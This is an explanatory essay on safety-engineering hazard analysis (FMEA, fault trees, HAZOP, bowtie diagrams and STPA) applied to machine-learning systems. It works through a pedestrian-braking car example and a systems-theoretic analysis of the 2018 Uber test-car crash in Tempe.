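# Hazard analysis of AI systems with FMEA, HAZOP, bowtie and STPA

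## What hazard analysis is and where its methods came from

Hazard analysis is a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm, done before any accident happens. Engineers developed it for weapons, aircraft and chemical plants, and some now apply it to products that contain machine learning. The output is usually a table or diagram showing what could go wrong, what might cause it, and what the designers intend to do about it. Most teams can name the obvious accidents without help, so a method is worth using only if it helps them find hazards they would otherwise miss.

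Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines a design piece by piece to find how each piece could depart from its intended behaviour. A bowtie diagram shows the barriers on either side of one loss of control, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies commands that would be dangerous in some situation. These methods rest on different ideas of how accidents happen, which came from the industries that needed them.

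A car that brakes for pedestrians is a convenient test case for all of these methods. It uses a forward-facing camera and a neural network trained on labelled pictures of streets. When the network marks a pedestrian in the car's path, a hand-written program commands the brakes. A human driver at the wheel can also brake.

### Losses, hazards and failures

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start from losses. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Death and injury come first for most systems, but they also count property damage, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information. For the car, the obvious loss is an injured pedestrian. Another is a passenger injured when the car brakes hard for a shadow and a lorry hits it from behind.

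The same handbook defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. In its example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether radioactive material gets out, so the release is the hazard. For the car, one hazard is that it does not keep a safe stopping distance from a person in the road. This is a hazard even if the person jumps clear. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard, not a hazard itself, and a team that lists it as the hazard has already narrowed its search to brakes.

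Standards define "hazard" differently. Those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) generally call a hazard a potential source of harm, so a moving car or a tank of chlorine would be a hazard. Such a source may be something the system cannot do without. In STPA, Leveson and Thomas count only states that designers want to prevent, so they exclude "aircraft in flight". The STPA sense is narrower and easier for a designer to act on. People easily mix the two senses. For example, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, gloss hazards as "sources of harm" in a passage that describes STPA.

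Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which specifies what the system must or must not do, such as "the car must keep a safe stopping distance from any person in the road". A second kind of constraint specifies what must happen to limit the loss if the hazard occurs. Neither kind should name a solution, because a constraint such as "the car must carry a second camera" rules out better solutions before anyone has thought of them.

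Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A component fails when it stops doing its job. Ericson's training slides, *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000), distinguish a failure from a fault, which is any undesired state of a part or system. A bulb that burns out has failed. If a computer instead opens the switch at the wrong moment, the dark lamp is a fault, but the bulb still works and replacing it won't help.

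That distinction matters because reliability and safety come apart. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its specification requires for a given time. Suppose the car's camera, network and brakes run for ten years without a breakdown, but the specification asked only for the detection of people on foot. The car then drives into a wheelchair user with every part in order, reliable and unsafe. Now suppose a different version, whose self-check trips so often that the car refuses to leave its parking space one morning in three. Its owner will hate it, but a parked car runs nobody over. (The trick works only where standing still is safe. An aircraft in flight has no parking space.)

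### How the methods came about

Rismani and colleagues date safety engineering as a discipline to around the Second World War, when military operators saw that many losses came from avoidable design flaws. Each later method addressed a problem that existing methods handled badly.

| Method | Question | Direction of work | What the team needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | How can each part fail, and what follows? | Upward from parts | A list of parts or functions and the ways each can fail |
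| Fault tree | Which combinations of events would produce this one unwanted event? | Downward from the event | A design detailed enough to trace causes, plus failure rates for a numerical answer |
| HAZOP | What if this flow, signal or step departs from the intention? | From a deviation, back to causes and forward to consequences | Drawings or a written procedure, and a clear statement of intent |
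| Bowtie | What stands between the causes, the loss of control and the harm? | Outward from a central event | An agreed central event, with causes, consequences and barriers |
| STPA | Which commands, given or withheld, would create a hazard, and why might that happen? | Downward from losses | Agreed losses and hazards, and a model of who or what controls what |

The US military published an FMEA procedure, MIL-P-1629, in 1949. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) also dates the method to 1949 but reports that the literature disagrees about both the date and the inventor. Some authors credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. MIL-STD-1629A, *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (US Department of Defense, 1980), replaced documents from 1974 and 1977, so a reader who sees only one of these three will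 think the method is decades younger than it is.

In the US Department of Defense's procedure, the analyst records all probable failures, works out the effect of each on the system, identifies the single failures that matter most and ranks everything by severity. For the car, one row might record that ice covers the lens, the network receives a white image and marks no pedestrian, and the car does not brake. The method suits equipment whose parts break in familiar ways, but it follows one failure at a time, so it can miss an accident that needs several small things to go wrong together.

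That gap became a serious problem with Minuteman, an American nuclear missile. The Air Force needed to know how likely an unordered launch was, and such a launch might require a combination of faults. Ericson credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories with inventing the fault tree in about 1961. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* dates the start of the work to 1962. The method existed by 15 September 1962, the date of the Bell study cited in Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which set out the Minuteman analysis.

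A fault tree starts with one unwanted event at the top and works down through logic gates to its causes. For example, the top event "the car does not slow for a pedestrian in its path" occurs if the automatic braking does nothing AND the driver does nothing. The automatic braking does nothing if ice covers the lens OR the network misses the person OR the brakes fail. If the analyst has probabilities for the events at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the top event. Ericson gives the usual formula for a part with a constant failure rate λ, which fails within time T with probability 1 − e^(−λT), or about λT when λT is small. A part with a rate of one failure per million hours therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of failing within 1,000 hours of use. Probabilities multiply under an AND gate if the events are independent, and small probabilities roughly add under an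 OR gate.

Boeing's guide also explains why a reliability study was not enough. If a fuel line leaks, a reliability analyst asks whether the engine still runs within tolerance, while a safety analyst has to ask about fire, reduced range, uneven thrust, and whether the crew can close a valve in time. The Minuteman plan, however, relies on simplifying assumptions to get a number. Its ground rules assume that failures occur at random, count a fault that normal maintenance finds and repairs as present for 48 hours, and take as the baseline "the system as designed, properly connected and properly operated". These rules are reasonable for missile electronics, but they largely exclude mistakes in the design itself from the search.

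Chemical companies had trouble getting new plants to run. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one new para-xylene plant at the British firm ICI took about three years to reach full capacity, and that the company abandoned a vinyl acetate plant within six months of starting it up. ICI already had a technique called critical examination, for questioning management decisions. According to Flavell-While, in *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee applied it to the design of a phenol plant, spending three days a week for four months going through every part. The starting date of HAZOP depends on which step one counts. Crawley dates Gee's study to 1964 and the first trial of the full method, on a boiler plant, to 1968. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *HAZOP* lists a 1974 article by Lawley as the first publication, followed by an industry guide in 1977.

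Sources disagree about who developed the approach, as they do about its date. *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a history from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), describes it as "developed by Kletz", meaning Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser. Flavell-While says Kletz did not develop it, and quotes him as saying he was too busy running existing plants to take much interest. Crawley suggests two other ICI men, Fawcett and Mitchell.

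In a HAZOP, a team takes one section of the design, states what should happen there, and combines a quantity such as flow with a guideword such as "no" or "more". For the car, combining "late" with "marks the pedestrian" gives a deviation worth discussing. Because the team works from finished drawings, the study comes fairly late in the design process and takes time. IChemE's history describes a study at a plastics plant in Australia in 1977–78 that went through more than 100 piping and instrument diagrams.

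Bowties also came from ICI. In IChemE's history, James Hawksley, later ICI's group safety adviser, remembers David Gill presenting the technique on an internal course in 1975. This corrects the usual story, which begins at the University of Queensland in 1979. Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* traces the earliest mention to ICI course notes presented there that year, and *BowTie*, a news story on the UK government's website, also mentions a 1979 lecture at the university. According to IChemE, the notes belonged to a later run of the ICI course, and university staff received them only in 2007. Its account rests partly on old colleagues' memories, but it explains how an internal ICI document came to be credited to Australia.

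A bowtie diagram joins a fault tree, which runs back from an event to its causes, to an event tree, which runs forward to its possible outcomes. Oil companies adopted it after the Piper Alpha platform disaster in the North Sea in 1988. According to Pilkington, the inquiry under Lord Cullen found far too little understanding of hazards within operations. Pilkington also complains that hazard studies help to design a plant and then go unused. A bowtie puts their findings on one page for the people who run the plant. Shell led the adoption, but it is uncertain when it started. Pilkington says Shell funded research from the late 1980s, while an ICI engineer recalls showing the diagram to Shell staff for the first time in 1991.

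Software then led to accidents in which no component had failed. Leveson and Thomas describe the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose descent engines had to stop the moment its legs touched the ground. Sensors in the legs gave false signals as the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the programmers had the landing routine start early to spread the load on the processor. The software registered a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Analysts using FMEA could have caught this only if they had listed the sensors' normal behaviour as a failure.

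Leveson developed STPA in response, basing it on a theory that accidents are failures of control. Analysts can start while the system is still a sketch because they don't need a parts list. They treat software, operators and managers alike as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. The STPA Handbook, written by the method's developers, claims that in comparisons STPA found everything the older methods did and more.

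### What a learned component changes

Leveson and Thomas point out that ordinary software, like a neural network, does not fail at random, so failure rates never fitted it well. But an engineer could read the lander's written requirements and code afterwards to find the gap. Much of that written record is missing for a learned component, one whose behaviour comes from training on data.

The car's brake program can be specified in one line: if the car will reach the person in less than a set number of seconds, brake. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for which patterns of pixels make a pedestrian, and if they could, they would have little need to train a network. Developers instead state the task and supply examples, which stand in for the missing specification but don't cover every case. When the network ignores a man carrying a sheet of plywood, it violates the requirement to "mark every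 pedestrian", but no requirement covers what it should have done with the plywood. This gap most affects methods that start from a system's parts and their intended behavior. The car's losses and hazards are the same whatever processes the camera images, so the first steps of STPA are barely affected. The later step, explaining why a dangerous command might occur, has the same problem.

Failure probabilities are also harder to estimate for neural networks. A valve's failure rate depends on pressure and wear, which engineers can measure and reproduce, whereas a network's error rate depends on the images it receives. A rate measured on sunny Californian streets may be of little use in a Norwegian December. A network's errors also cluster, because successive images are similar. Suppose a network misses a pedestrian in one image out of a hundred. If the misses were independent, the probability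 of ten in a row would be 0.01^10, or one in 10^20. But ten successive images show the same person in the same coat against the same low sun. If the network misses the first, it may well miss the other nine, so the true probability could be much closer to one in a hundred. A fault tree that multiplies the probabilities of those misses will produce a very small number that is worthless as an estimate.

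When the network misses a person, the camera still works, the processor does every multiplication correctly, and each of the network's internal weights has exactly the value that training gave it. In Ericson's terms, the miss is a fault without a failed component. The developers can collect more pictures of people in low sun and train the network again, add a radar, or forbid the function in those conditions. But they usually cannot find a faulty line of code and correct it, as the lander's programmers could have done.

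Retraining also makes the effects of a change harder to trace. An engineer who changes one line of the brake program can often trace what depends on it, though large programs can also behave unexpectedly. Retraining can shift thousands or millions of weights at once, and a network that has improved at night may have unintentionally become worse at recognising children. Test results and error rates from the old version are then evidence about a component that is no longer in the car. A team that retrains every month has to decide each time which rows of its FMEA still hold.

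## The STAMP model of accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which Nancy Leveson published in *Safety Science* in 2004 and later developed in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. According to STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. The cause can be a broken part, but it can also be a missing requirement, a mistaken belief or a rule that nobody enforces. Analysts who think accidents begin with broken parts will mostly find causes of that kind, because their theory of accidents affects where they look.

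### Safety as a property of the whole system

Older methods divide a system into parts, study each part and combine the results. Leveson and Thomas explain that this works only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the system, if the parts don't influence one another through feedback, and if the analyst can study their interactions two at a time. Weight meets these conditions, because a machine's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts. Leveson and Thomas accept that safety came close enough to meeting them in older electromechanical systems.

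In those systems, an accident often looks like a chain of events. Moisture gets into a steel tank, corrosion weakens the metal, the tank bursts under pressure and a fragment hits someone. An engineer can break the chain at any link, for example by using thicker steel or putting a screen around the tank.

They describe a 2012 landing in Moscow that is harder to treat this way. Thrust reversers slow an aircraft on the runway but are dangerous in the air, so software blocks them until switches detect weight on the wheels. The aircraft, a Tupolev, touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. The accident can be described as a chain of events, but none of those events was a failure that could be repaired, because the software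 did what its designers intended and the pilots did what had worked on every other landing.

Leveson therefore treats safety as an emergent property, which comes from how a system's parts interact. Nobody can tell whether the reverser software is safe without knowing about crosswinds and pilots' habits. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies the argument to general-purpose AI. He argues that the field mistakes a model's reliability for safety, and that developers can design safety into a system but not into a model alone.

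### Four conditions for control

If accidents come from interactions, something has to constrain those interactions. In Leveson and Thomas's example, too many flights would try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm if every airline picked its own times and routes, so air traffic controllers keep them apart. In STAMP, programs, companies and government agencies can be controllers too. A controller issues a command that changes the process, receives feedback about the change, and uses that feedback to choose the next command.

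Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, sets out four conditions that a controller needs. The car that brakes for pedestrians can lose any of them:

- **A goal.** The controller needs an objective and safety constraints to enforce. If the requirements limit needless braking but say nothing about missed pedestrians, the developers will tune the car for a smooth ride.
- **A means of action.** The controller must be able to change the state of the process. On black ice, a correct and timely brake command may do very little.
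- **Observation.** The controller must be able to find out what state the process is in. Mud on the lens hides the person in the road.
- **A model of the process.** The controller needs an accurate picture of what it controls. Suppose a child walks behind a parked van. If the program deletes the child once she leaves the image, it will plan as if the street were empty.

Missing feedback can lead even an expert controller to act wrongly. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose rudder pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator left out this movement, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Fixing the software was better than strengthening the pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

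Dobbe adds that a person who supervises AI also needs a model of how the AI behaves. He reports Leveson's view that accidents often occur when a controller's model does not match the process. The controller then gives an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, gives a command at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Analysts use STPA to look for these errors in advance.

A controller can also have another controller above it. The brake program commands the wheels, the driver supervises the program, the manufacturer shapes both through design and instructions, and a regulator sets limits for the manufacturer. Commands go down this hierarchy and feedback comes up. Near the top, a command may be a budget or a training rule, and the feedback may be crash statistics that arrive a year late.

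Control can also weaken gradually. *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2019) traces STAMP's basis to a framework Jens Rasmussen published in 1997. One of Rasmussen's principles is that systems migrate from safe to unsafe under pressures such as cost. For example, if a company drops one check and no accident follows, the check looks unnecessary and the next one becomes easier to drop.

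### The Tempe crash as a chain of failures

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The timings below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

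| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction | Continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere | Continued |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane | Continued |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane | Continued |
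| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | – | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software suppressed the brakes for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

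The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had been looking towards the place where she kept it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash.

In a chain-of-events account of the Uber crash, a pedestrian crosses at night away from a crosswalk, the software misclassifies her, the system delays braking, the operator is watching her phone, and the car hits the pedestrian. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors. The investigators found no mechanical defect, and the driving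 system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### The same crash as inadequate control

Causal Analysis using Systems Theory (CAST) is the accident investigation method built on STAMP. An investigator works out who or what controlled the process, then looks for safety constraints that nobody enforced at each level of control, and why. The NTSB's report contains enough facts for a rough CAST analysis.

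The software lost its model of the process because it discarded the record of where the woman had been each time it reclassified her. Someone walking steadily across the road became a series of new objects, each of which seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. Uber also limited the software's means of action by capping automatic braking at 0.71 g, although the police found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. As for the goal, the design protected against needless braking, but no constraint required the car to reduce the harm from a crash it could not avoid.

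Volvo had fitted its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module had no way to rank their commands if both tried to brake. In STAMP, this is a conflict between two controllers of one process. Uber resolved it by disabling one controller without replacing everything it could do. In simulations that Volvo later ran itself, assuming perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

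The design relied on the operator to act during the second in which the software held back the brakes, but the car didn't signal when that second began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react. Her model of the car also matters, because she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. More reliable software can make an operator worse at supervising it, since research cited by the NTSB shows that people notice a machine's failures less well as those failures become rarer.

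Uber's managers had weakened this supervision about five months earlier. Test cars used to carry two people, one to watch the road and one to log events. A new tablet made logging easier, so Uber gave both jobs to one person and could run more cars. Cameras faced the operators, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Managers should have realized from this that the rule needed enforcement. Uber had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations did the safety manager's job as an extra duty. The weakening of supervision is a clear case of Rasmussen's drift, in which every step had an ordinary technical or commercial reason.

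Arizona required no application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person on board. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports but did not evaluate them. The state could stop testing, and its governor ordered Uber to suspend its tests eight days after the crash, but the state lacked the information that might have prompted it to act sooner.

This version shows more clearly than the chain of events how the controllers depended on one another. The engineers could justify the braking delay because an operator was watching, and the managers could justify removing the second person because the tablet had made the job easier. Each decision looks tolerable until it is considered alongside the assumptions behind the other. The remedies change too, since dismissing the operator would leave her replacement with the same car and the same one-second delay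 without a warning. Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history after reclassification, turned Volvo's braking back on, restored the second person and added a camera that detects when an operator looks away.

Still, the NTSB found nearly all of this without STAMP. Its report discusses the company's safety culture and the state's oversight at length, and describes the second operator and Volvo's brakes as lost "layers of safety redundancy". STAMP mostly helps organise these facts. It also corrects the impression, which the word "layers" can give, that the safeguards were independent. The operator was a weaker safeguard partly because the automation usually worked.

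### How STAMP compares with other models on this crash

Stanton and colleagues applied eight accident analysis methods to the Tempe crash, including fault trees, bowties and CAST. They were looking for a method that a possible British road collision investigation branch could use. Only CAST and AcciMap covered all six levels of the system, from equipment up to government. AcciMap, which is based on Rasmussen's work, shows the events, decisions and actions at each level and how they contributed to the accident.

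They recommended AcciMap, which met six of Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation, more than any other method. It missed only the principle about migration from safe to unsafe. They rated AcciMap and fault trees highest for methodological quality, and AcciMap alone highest for practicality. In *Actor Map and AcciMap*, Stanton also used the method to move attention from the driver and pedestrian to the wider influences on the crash. An analyst can evidently get this wider view without thinking in terms of control.

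The comparison somewhat favoured AcciMap. Seven of the criteria came from Rasmussen, whose work underlies AcciMap, and the researchers say it's perhaps no surprise that AcciMap did well on them. They scored practicality from their own expertise and experience with the methods, so those scores are judgements, not measurements of how other teams would perform. Stanton co-created one of the losing methods, which counts in the group's favour. The RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, published a version of the study, *Models and methods for collision analysis*, in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its final report, so the evidence was also early. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that STAMP is the only systemic model worth using, but weak evidence that AcciMap is better.

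### Objections to STAMP

The results of a STAMP analysis depend heavily on the analyst, who must decide which controllers to include, and careful analysts may decide differently. At the crash site in Tempe, the central reservation had decorative brickwork that looked like a path, along with signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks. One analyst might include the city as a controller that had sent pedestrians contradictory signals, while another might not think of it. Defenders can reply that other methods have the same weakness. Stanton and colleagues raise this concern about AcciMap and fault trees, neither of which has a built-in scheme for classifying causes. A drawn control structure makes it easier for a reviewer to notice a missing controller, but one can still be overlooked.

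STAMP also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that people, like software, do not fail at random, so probabilities would be misleading. They cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Their warning about bad estimates is fair, but some decisions still require an estimate. Uber's braking delay was meant to reduce unnecessary braking, but it increased the risk of braking too late. A STAMP analysis can show that the car needs constraints on both errors, but the developers still have to measure how often each occurs before they can choose a setting. After the crash, Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

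Another objection is that no accident could count against STAMP, because an analyst can always say afterwards that control was inadequate. Even if a meteorite hit the car, the analyst could blame the lack of protection against meteorites. The best reply is that STAMP is a way of looking for causes, and that event-chain models are no easier to refute, since an analyst can also write a chain for any accident. Researchers can test whether teams that use STAMP find more real hazards in advance than teams that don't. The Tempe analysis can't settle this, because it was written after the crash, when the outcome was already known.

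Leveson and Thomas say that their approach still covers component failures and adds unsafe interactions. STAMP treats a failed camera, for example, as a loss of observation. But it does not list the ways a camera can fail, so a team still needs the kind of component knowledge that FMEA collects.

The same limit applies to learned components. "The software had the wrong model of the process" correctly describes the Tempe crash, but it doesn't explain why the software never recognised a pedestrian. The NTSB is not entirely consistent about the reason. In one passage, it says the software didn't recognise the pedestrian because she was away from a crosswalk. In another, it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume they meant to cross there. The first would be a problem with recognition and the second with prediction, and engineers would have to look inside the driving system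 to find out which to fix.

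## Carrying out an STPA of an automated vehicle or aircraft

An STPA has four steps. The team agrees on losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who or what controls what, looks for commands that would be dangerous, and works out how each could come about. Leveson and Thomas want every result to refer back to the results it came from, so that a reader can trace a requirement on the brake program to the injury it should prevent. Teams often have to go back a step. For example, if a dangerous command matches none of the listed hazards, the list is probably missing one.

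### Losses, hazards and the boundary

The system boundary encloses everything the designers have some control over. For the pedestrian-braking car, that means the camera, the network, the brake program, the brakes and the driver, whom the designers influence through the pedals, the dashboard and the manual. Pedestrians, the weather and the lorry behind are outside it.

The first step produces a short list of losses and hazards, with each hazard linked to its losses:

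- **L-1:** death or injury of someone outside the car
- **L-2:** death or injury of someone in the car
- **L-3:** damage to the car or other property
- **H-1:** the car is closer to a person in its path than the distance it needs to stop [L-1]
- **H-2:** the car slows abruptly when nothing in its path requires it [L-1, L-2, L-3]

H-1 is deliberately worded without "safe". Leveson and Thomas warn against describing hazards with phrases such as "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which don't identify the condition to prevent. They also suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten.

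"The network misses a pedestrian" is a cause of H-1, as brake failure is, so it doesn't belong on the list of hazards. A team that lists it might never consider cases where the network detects the pedestrian but the car still doesn't stop.

The team derives the first safety constraints by inverting H-1 and H-2. It also needs a constraint that if the car can no longer stop in time, it must still reduce its speed as much as it can. Uber's test car lacked this constraint.

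### The control structure

The second step produces a diagram in which each level has authority over the levels below it. The driver is at the top, the brake program is in the middle, and the brakes and the moving car are at the bottom. The driver can switch the program on or off, override it with the accelerator, or bypass it by pressing the brake pedal. The program has one command, "brake", which specifies the force. Feedback goes up the diagram. The program receives the car's speed and the network's marks, and the driver sees a dashboard light and the road.

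Leveson and Thomas use a controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The brake program has to stop the car for people in its path, so the team asks what information the program needs to do that.

| What the program must know | Possible feedback | In the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a person is in the path | Marks from the network | Yes |
| How far away the person is | Size and position of the mark | Indirectly |
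| How fast the car is going | Wheel speed | Yes |
| How well the tyres grip | Wheel slip, temperature, wiper use | No |
| Whether the brakes responded | Measured deceleration | No |

The last two rows show gaps in the design, and the team has found them without considering a single failure.

Vague labels such as "command" or "status" are a common mistake here, because the analyst needs to know which command is meant in the next step. Another is to draw the wiring. The diagram shows what information can pass between controllers, regardless of which cable carries it. An arrow labelled "brake" means only that the program can send the command, not that the brakes will work.

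Analysts can reasonably disagree about where to put the network in the control structure. In this car, a separate program uses the network's output to choose the car's actions, so the network belongs on the feedback path. If a single network turned images directly into steering and braking commands, it would be the controller.

### Unsafe control actions for "brake"

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas sort UCAs into four categories, which they call provably complete: the command is not given, is given, is badly timed, or lasts for the wrong duration. The analysis can still miss UCAs, because the team has to think of the contexts.

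| Kind | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | UCA-1: The program does not command braking when a person is in the car's path | H-1 |
| Given | UCA-2: The program commands hard braking when the path is clear | H-2 |
| Given | UCA-3: The program commands gentle braking when only full braking would stop the car short of a person | H-1 |
| Too late | UCA-4: The program commands braking less than 1.4 s before the car would reach a person, at 50 km/h on a dry road | H-1 |
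| Too early | UCA-5: The program commands hard braking for a person who is crossing 100 m ahead | H-2 |
| Stopped too soon | UCA-6: The program releases the brakes while the car is moving and the person is still in its path | H-1 |
| Applied too long | UCA-7: The program keeps braking after the person has left and the road is clear | H-2 |

The handbook's own examples leave "too late" as a number to be determined. For the car, suppose that the brakes take 0.5 s to respond and then slow it by 8 m/s². At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the stopping distance is:

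- distance before the brakes respond: 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 m
- distance while braking: 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) = 12.1 m
- total: 19.0 m, which the car would cover in 1.4 s at its original speed

The brake command must come at least 1.4 s before the car would hit the person if it kept its speed. The stop itself takes longer, about 2.2 s, because the car is slowing down. If the command comes with only 1.0 s left, the car hits the person at about 33 km/h. The network has to mark the person before the command is due. Suppose it processes ten images a second and the program waits for three marks in a row. The first mark must then come at least 0.2 s before the command, when the person is about 22 m away.

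People often write the result of a UCA where the context should be, as in "the program brakes, resulting in a collision". Nobody can turn that into a requirement, because it doesn't specify when braking is wrong. A similar mistake is to write a belief into the context, as in "the program brakes when it wrongly detects a person". The context should be the true state of the road, which here is that the path is clear. The false detection belongs in the next step, as one possible explanation for the braking.

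Teams also wrongly delete UCAs because a safeguard exists. UCA-1 still matters even though the driver can brake, because the driver may be looking elsewhere. Analysts using STPA assume the worst case, and nobody would deliberately design a program to ignore pedestrians just because a driver is present.

Each UCA becomes a constraint when inverted. UCA-4 gives "the program must command full braking at least 1.4 s before the car would reach a person, at 50 km/h on a dry road". UCA-2 gives "the program must not command hard braking when the path is clear". These two constraints conflict when the network's detections are uncertain, as with Uber's braking delay.

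### Loss scenarios

In the fourth step, analysts explain how a UCA could happen and how a correct command could fail to work. *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a set of workshop slides by Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), provides four template sentences to start from, according to where the control loop first goes wrong. The controller may receive correct feedback and still act wrongly, or the feedback may not show the true situation. The command may not reach the process, or the process may receive it and not respond. For the car, it helps to divide the first case into errors in the decision rule and errors in the process model, which is the program's representation of the road.

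**Decision rule.** The engineers calculated that, for a car at 50 km/h, the program must command braking 1.4 s before the car would reach a pedestrian, and they wrote that time into the program as a fixed number. At 80 km/h the car needs 1.9 s. Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h when the network detects a woman in the road. The program gets her distance right and commands braking with 1.4 s left, as specified, but the car hits her at about 47 km/h. The constraint is that the program must command braking early enough for the car's actual speed.

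**Process model.** The car has one camera, so the program estimates a person's distance from their height in the image, assuming they are 1.7 m tall. A child 1.1 m tall steps out 19 m ahead. The network marks her accurately, but the program estimates that she is 29 m away. It doesn't brake until she is about 12 m away, and the car hits her at about 37 km/h. The constraint is that the program must not overestimate the distance to a person of any height.

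**Feedback.** A man bends down in the road to pick up his shopping. The training pictures mostly showed people walking upright, and the network doesn't mark him. The program receives an empty list, just as it would on a clear road, and drives on. One constraint is that the network must mark people in any posture, at least 22 m ahead at 50 km/h. Another, which is hard to meet, is that the program must not treat the road as empty when the network can't interpret the image.

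In a command-path scenario, the program commands full braking in time, but the driver's foot is resting on the accelerator. The brake module ignores the command because it treats any pressure on that pedal as a deliberate override. No unsafe control action (UCA) has occurred, so a team that stopped after the third step of STPA, which identifies UCAs, would miss this scenario. The constraints are that light pressure on the accelerator must not cancel emergency braking, and that the program must detect when the car isn't slowing.

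The controlled process can also respond badly. If a wet road limits deceleration to 5 m/s², the car needs about 26 m to stop from 50 km/h, and a braking command timed correctly for a dry road comes too late. The control structure had already shown that the program has no information about grip.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in this step is to list single causes, such as "sensor failure" or "delayed feedback", without explaining how they lead to the hazard. Such a list is close to an FMEA. It would probably include a broken camera, but it would leave out the scenario with the child, because that scenario contains no failure.

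### When the process model is learned

The child's scenario is fairly easy to find because someone typed 1.7 m into the program. If a neural network estimated the distance instead, it could have learned a similar assumption from pictures of adults. That assumption would be spread over thousands of weights, and no engineer could find it by reading them. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and reward, states more generally that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting for trained ones.

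Analysts can still ask what shaped the network's process model, starting with the training data. They can check whether the pictures included small children, people in wheelchairs and people bending down, and at what distances. They can also ask who decided which pictures were too blurred to keep. If a group is missing from the data, that is a good reason to write a scenario and test it, although the answers don't prove what the network learned.

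Analysts next examine the network's confidence. Many networks attach a score to each mark, and the receiving program ignores marks below a cut-off. If the brake program receives only the marks above the cut-off, it can't distinguish a doubtful shape from an empty road, so the design omits available feedback. Passing on the score helps only if it reflects how often the network is right. A score of 0.9 does not guarantee that the network is right nine times in ten, especially on images unlike those it was trained on.

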